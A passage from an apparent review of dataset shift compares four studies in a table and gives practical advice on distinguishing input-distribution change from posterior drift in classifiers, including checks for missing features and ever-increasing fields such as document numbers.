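| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 to 47 census or traffic features | Comparison limited to shared inputs | Fall in accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | A few personal characteristics | Same experiments, similar recruitment within each project | Standardised change in an average |
| Lee | Business records, including document numbers | Almost none for some main features | Coverage of prediction sets |
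| Kamol and colleagues | Thousands of app features | Features chosen from early data | F1 and AUC |

Only Liu and colleagues divide a classifier's loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in the posterior, so their results are the best starting point for tabular data. If a model of people or traffic loses a lot of accuracy in a new region, posterior drift is the better first guess. The operator should look for a missing feature and label some local cases before trying importance weights. If the population is the same but a few years have passed, a change in the inputs is a reasonable first guess, though there is much less evidence for this.

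When people are trying to evade the classifier, the operator should expect both the input distribution and the posterior to change, and should not take stable inputs as evidence that the posterior is stable. If the features include document numbers, dates or anything else that always increases, it is best to remove them and repeat the tests before guessing which kind of change occurred.
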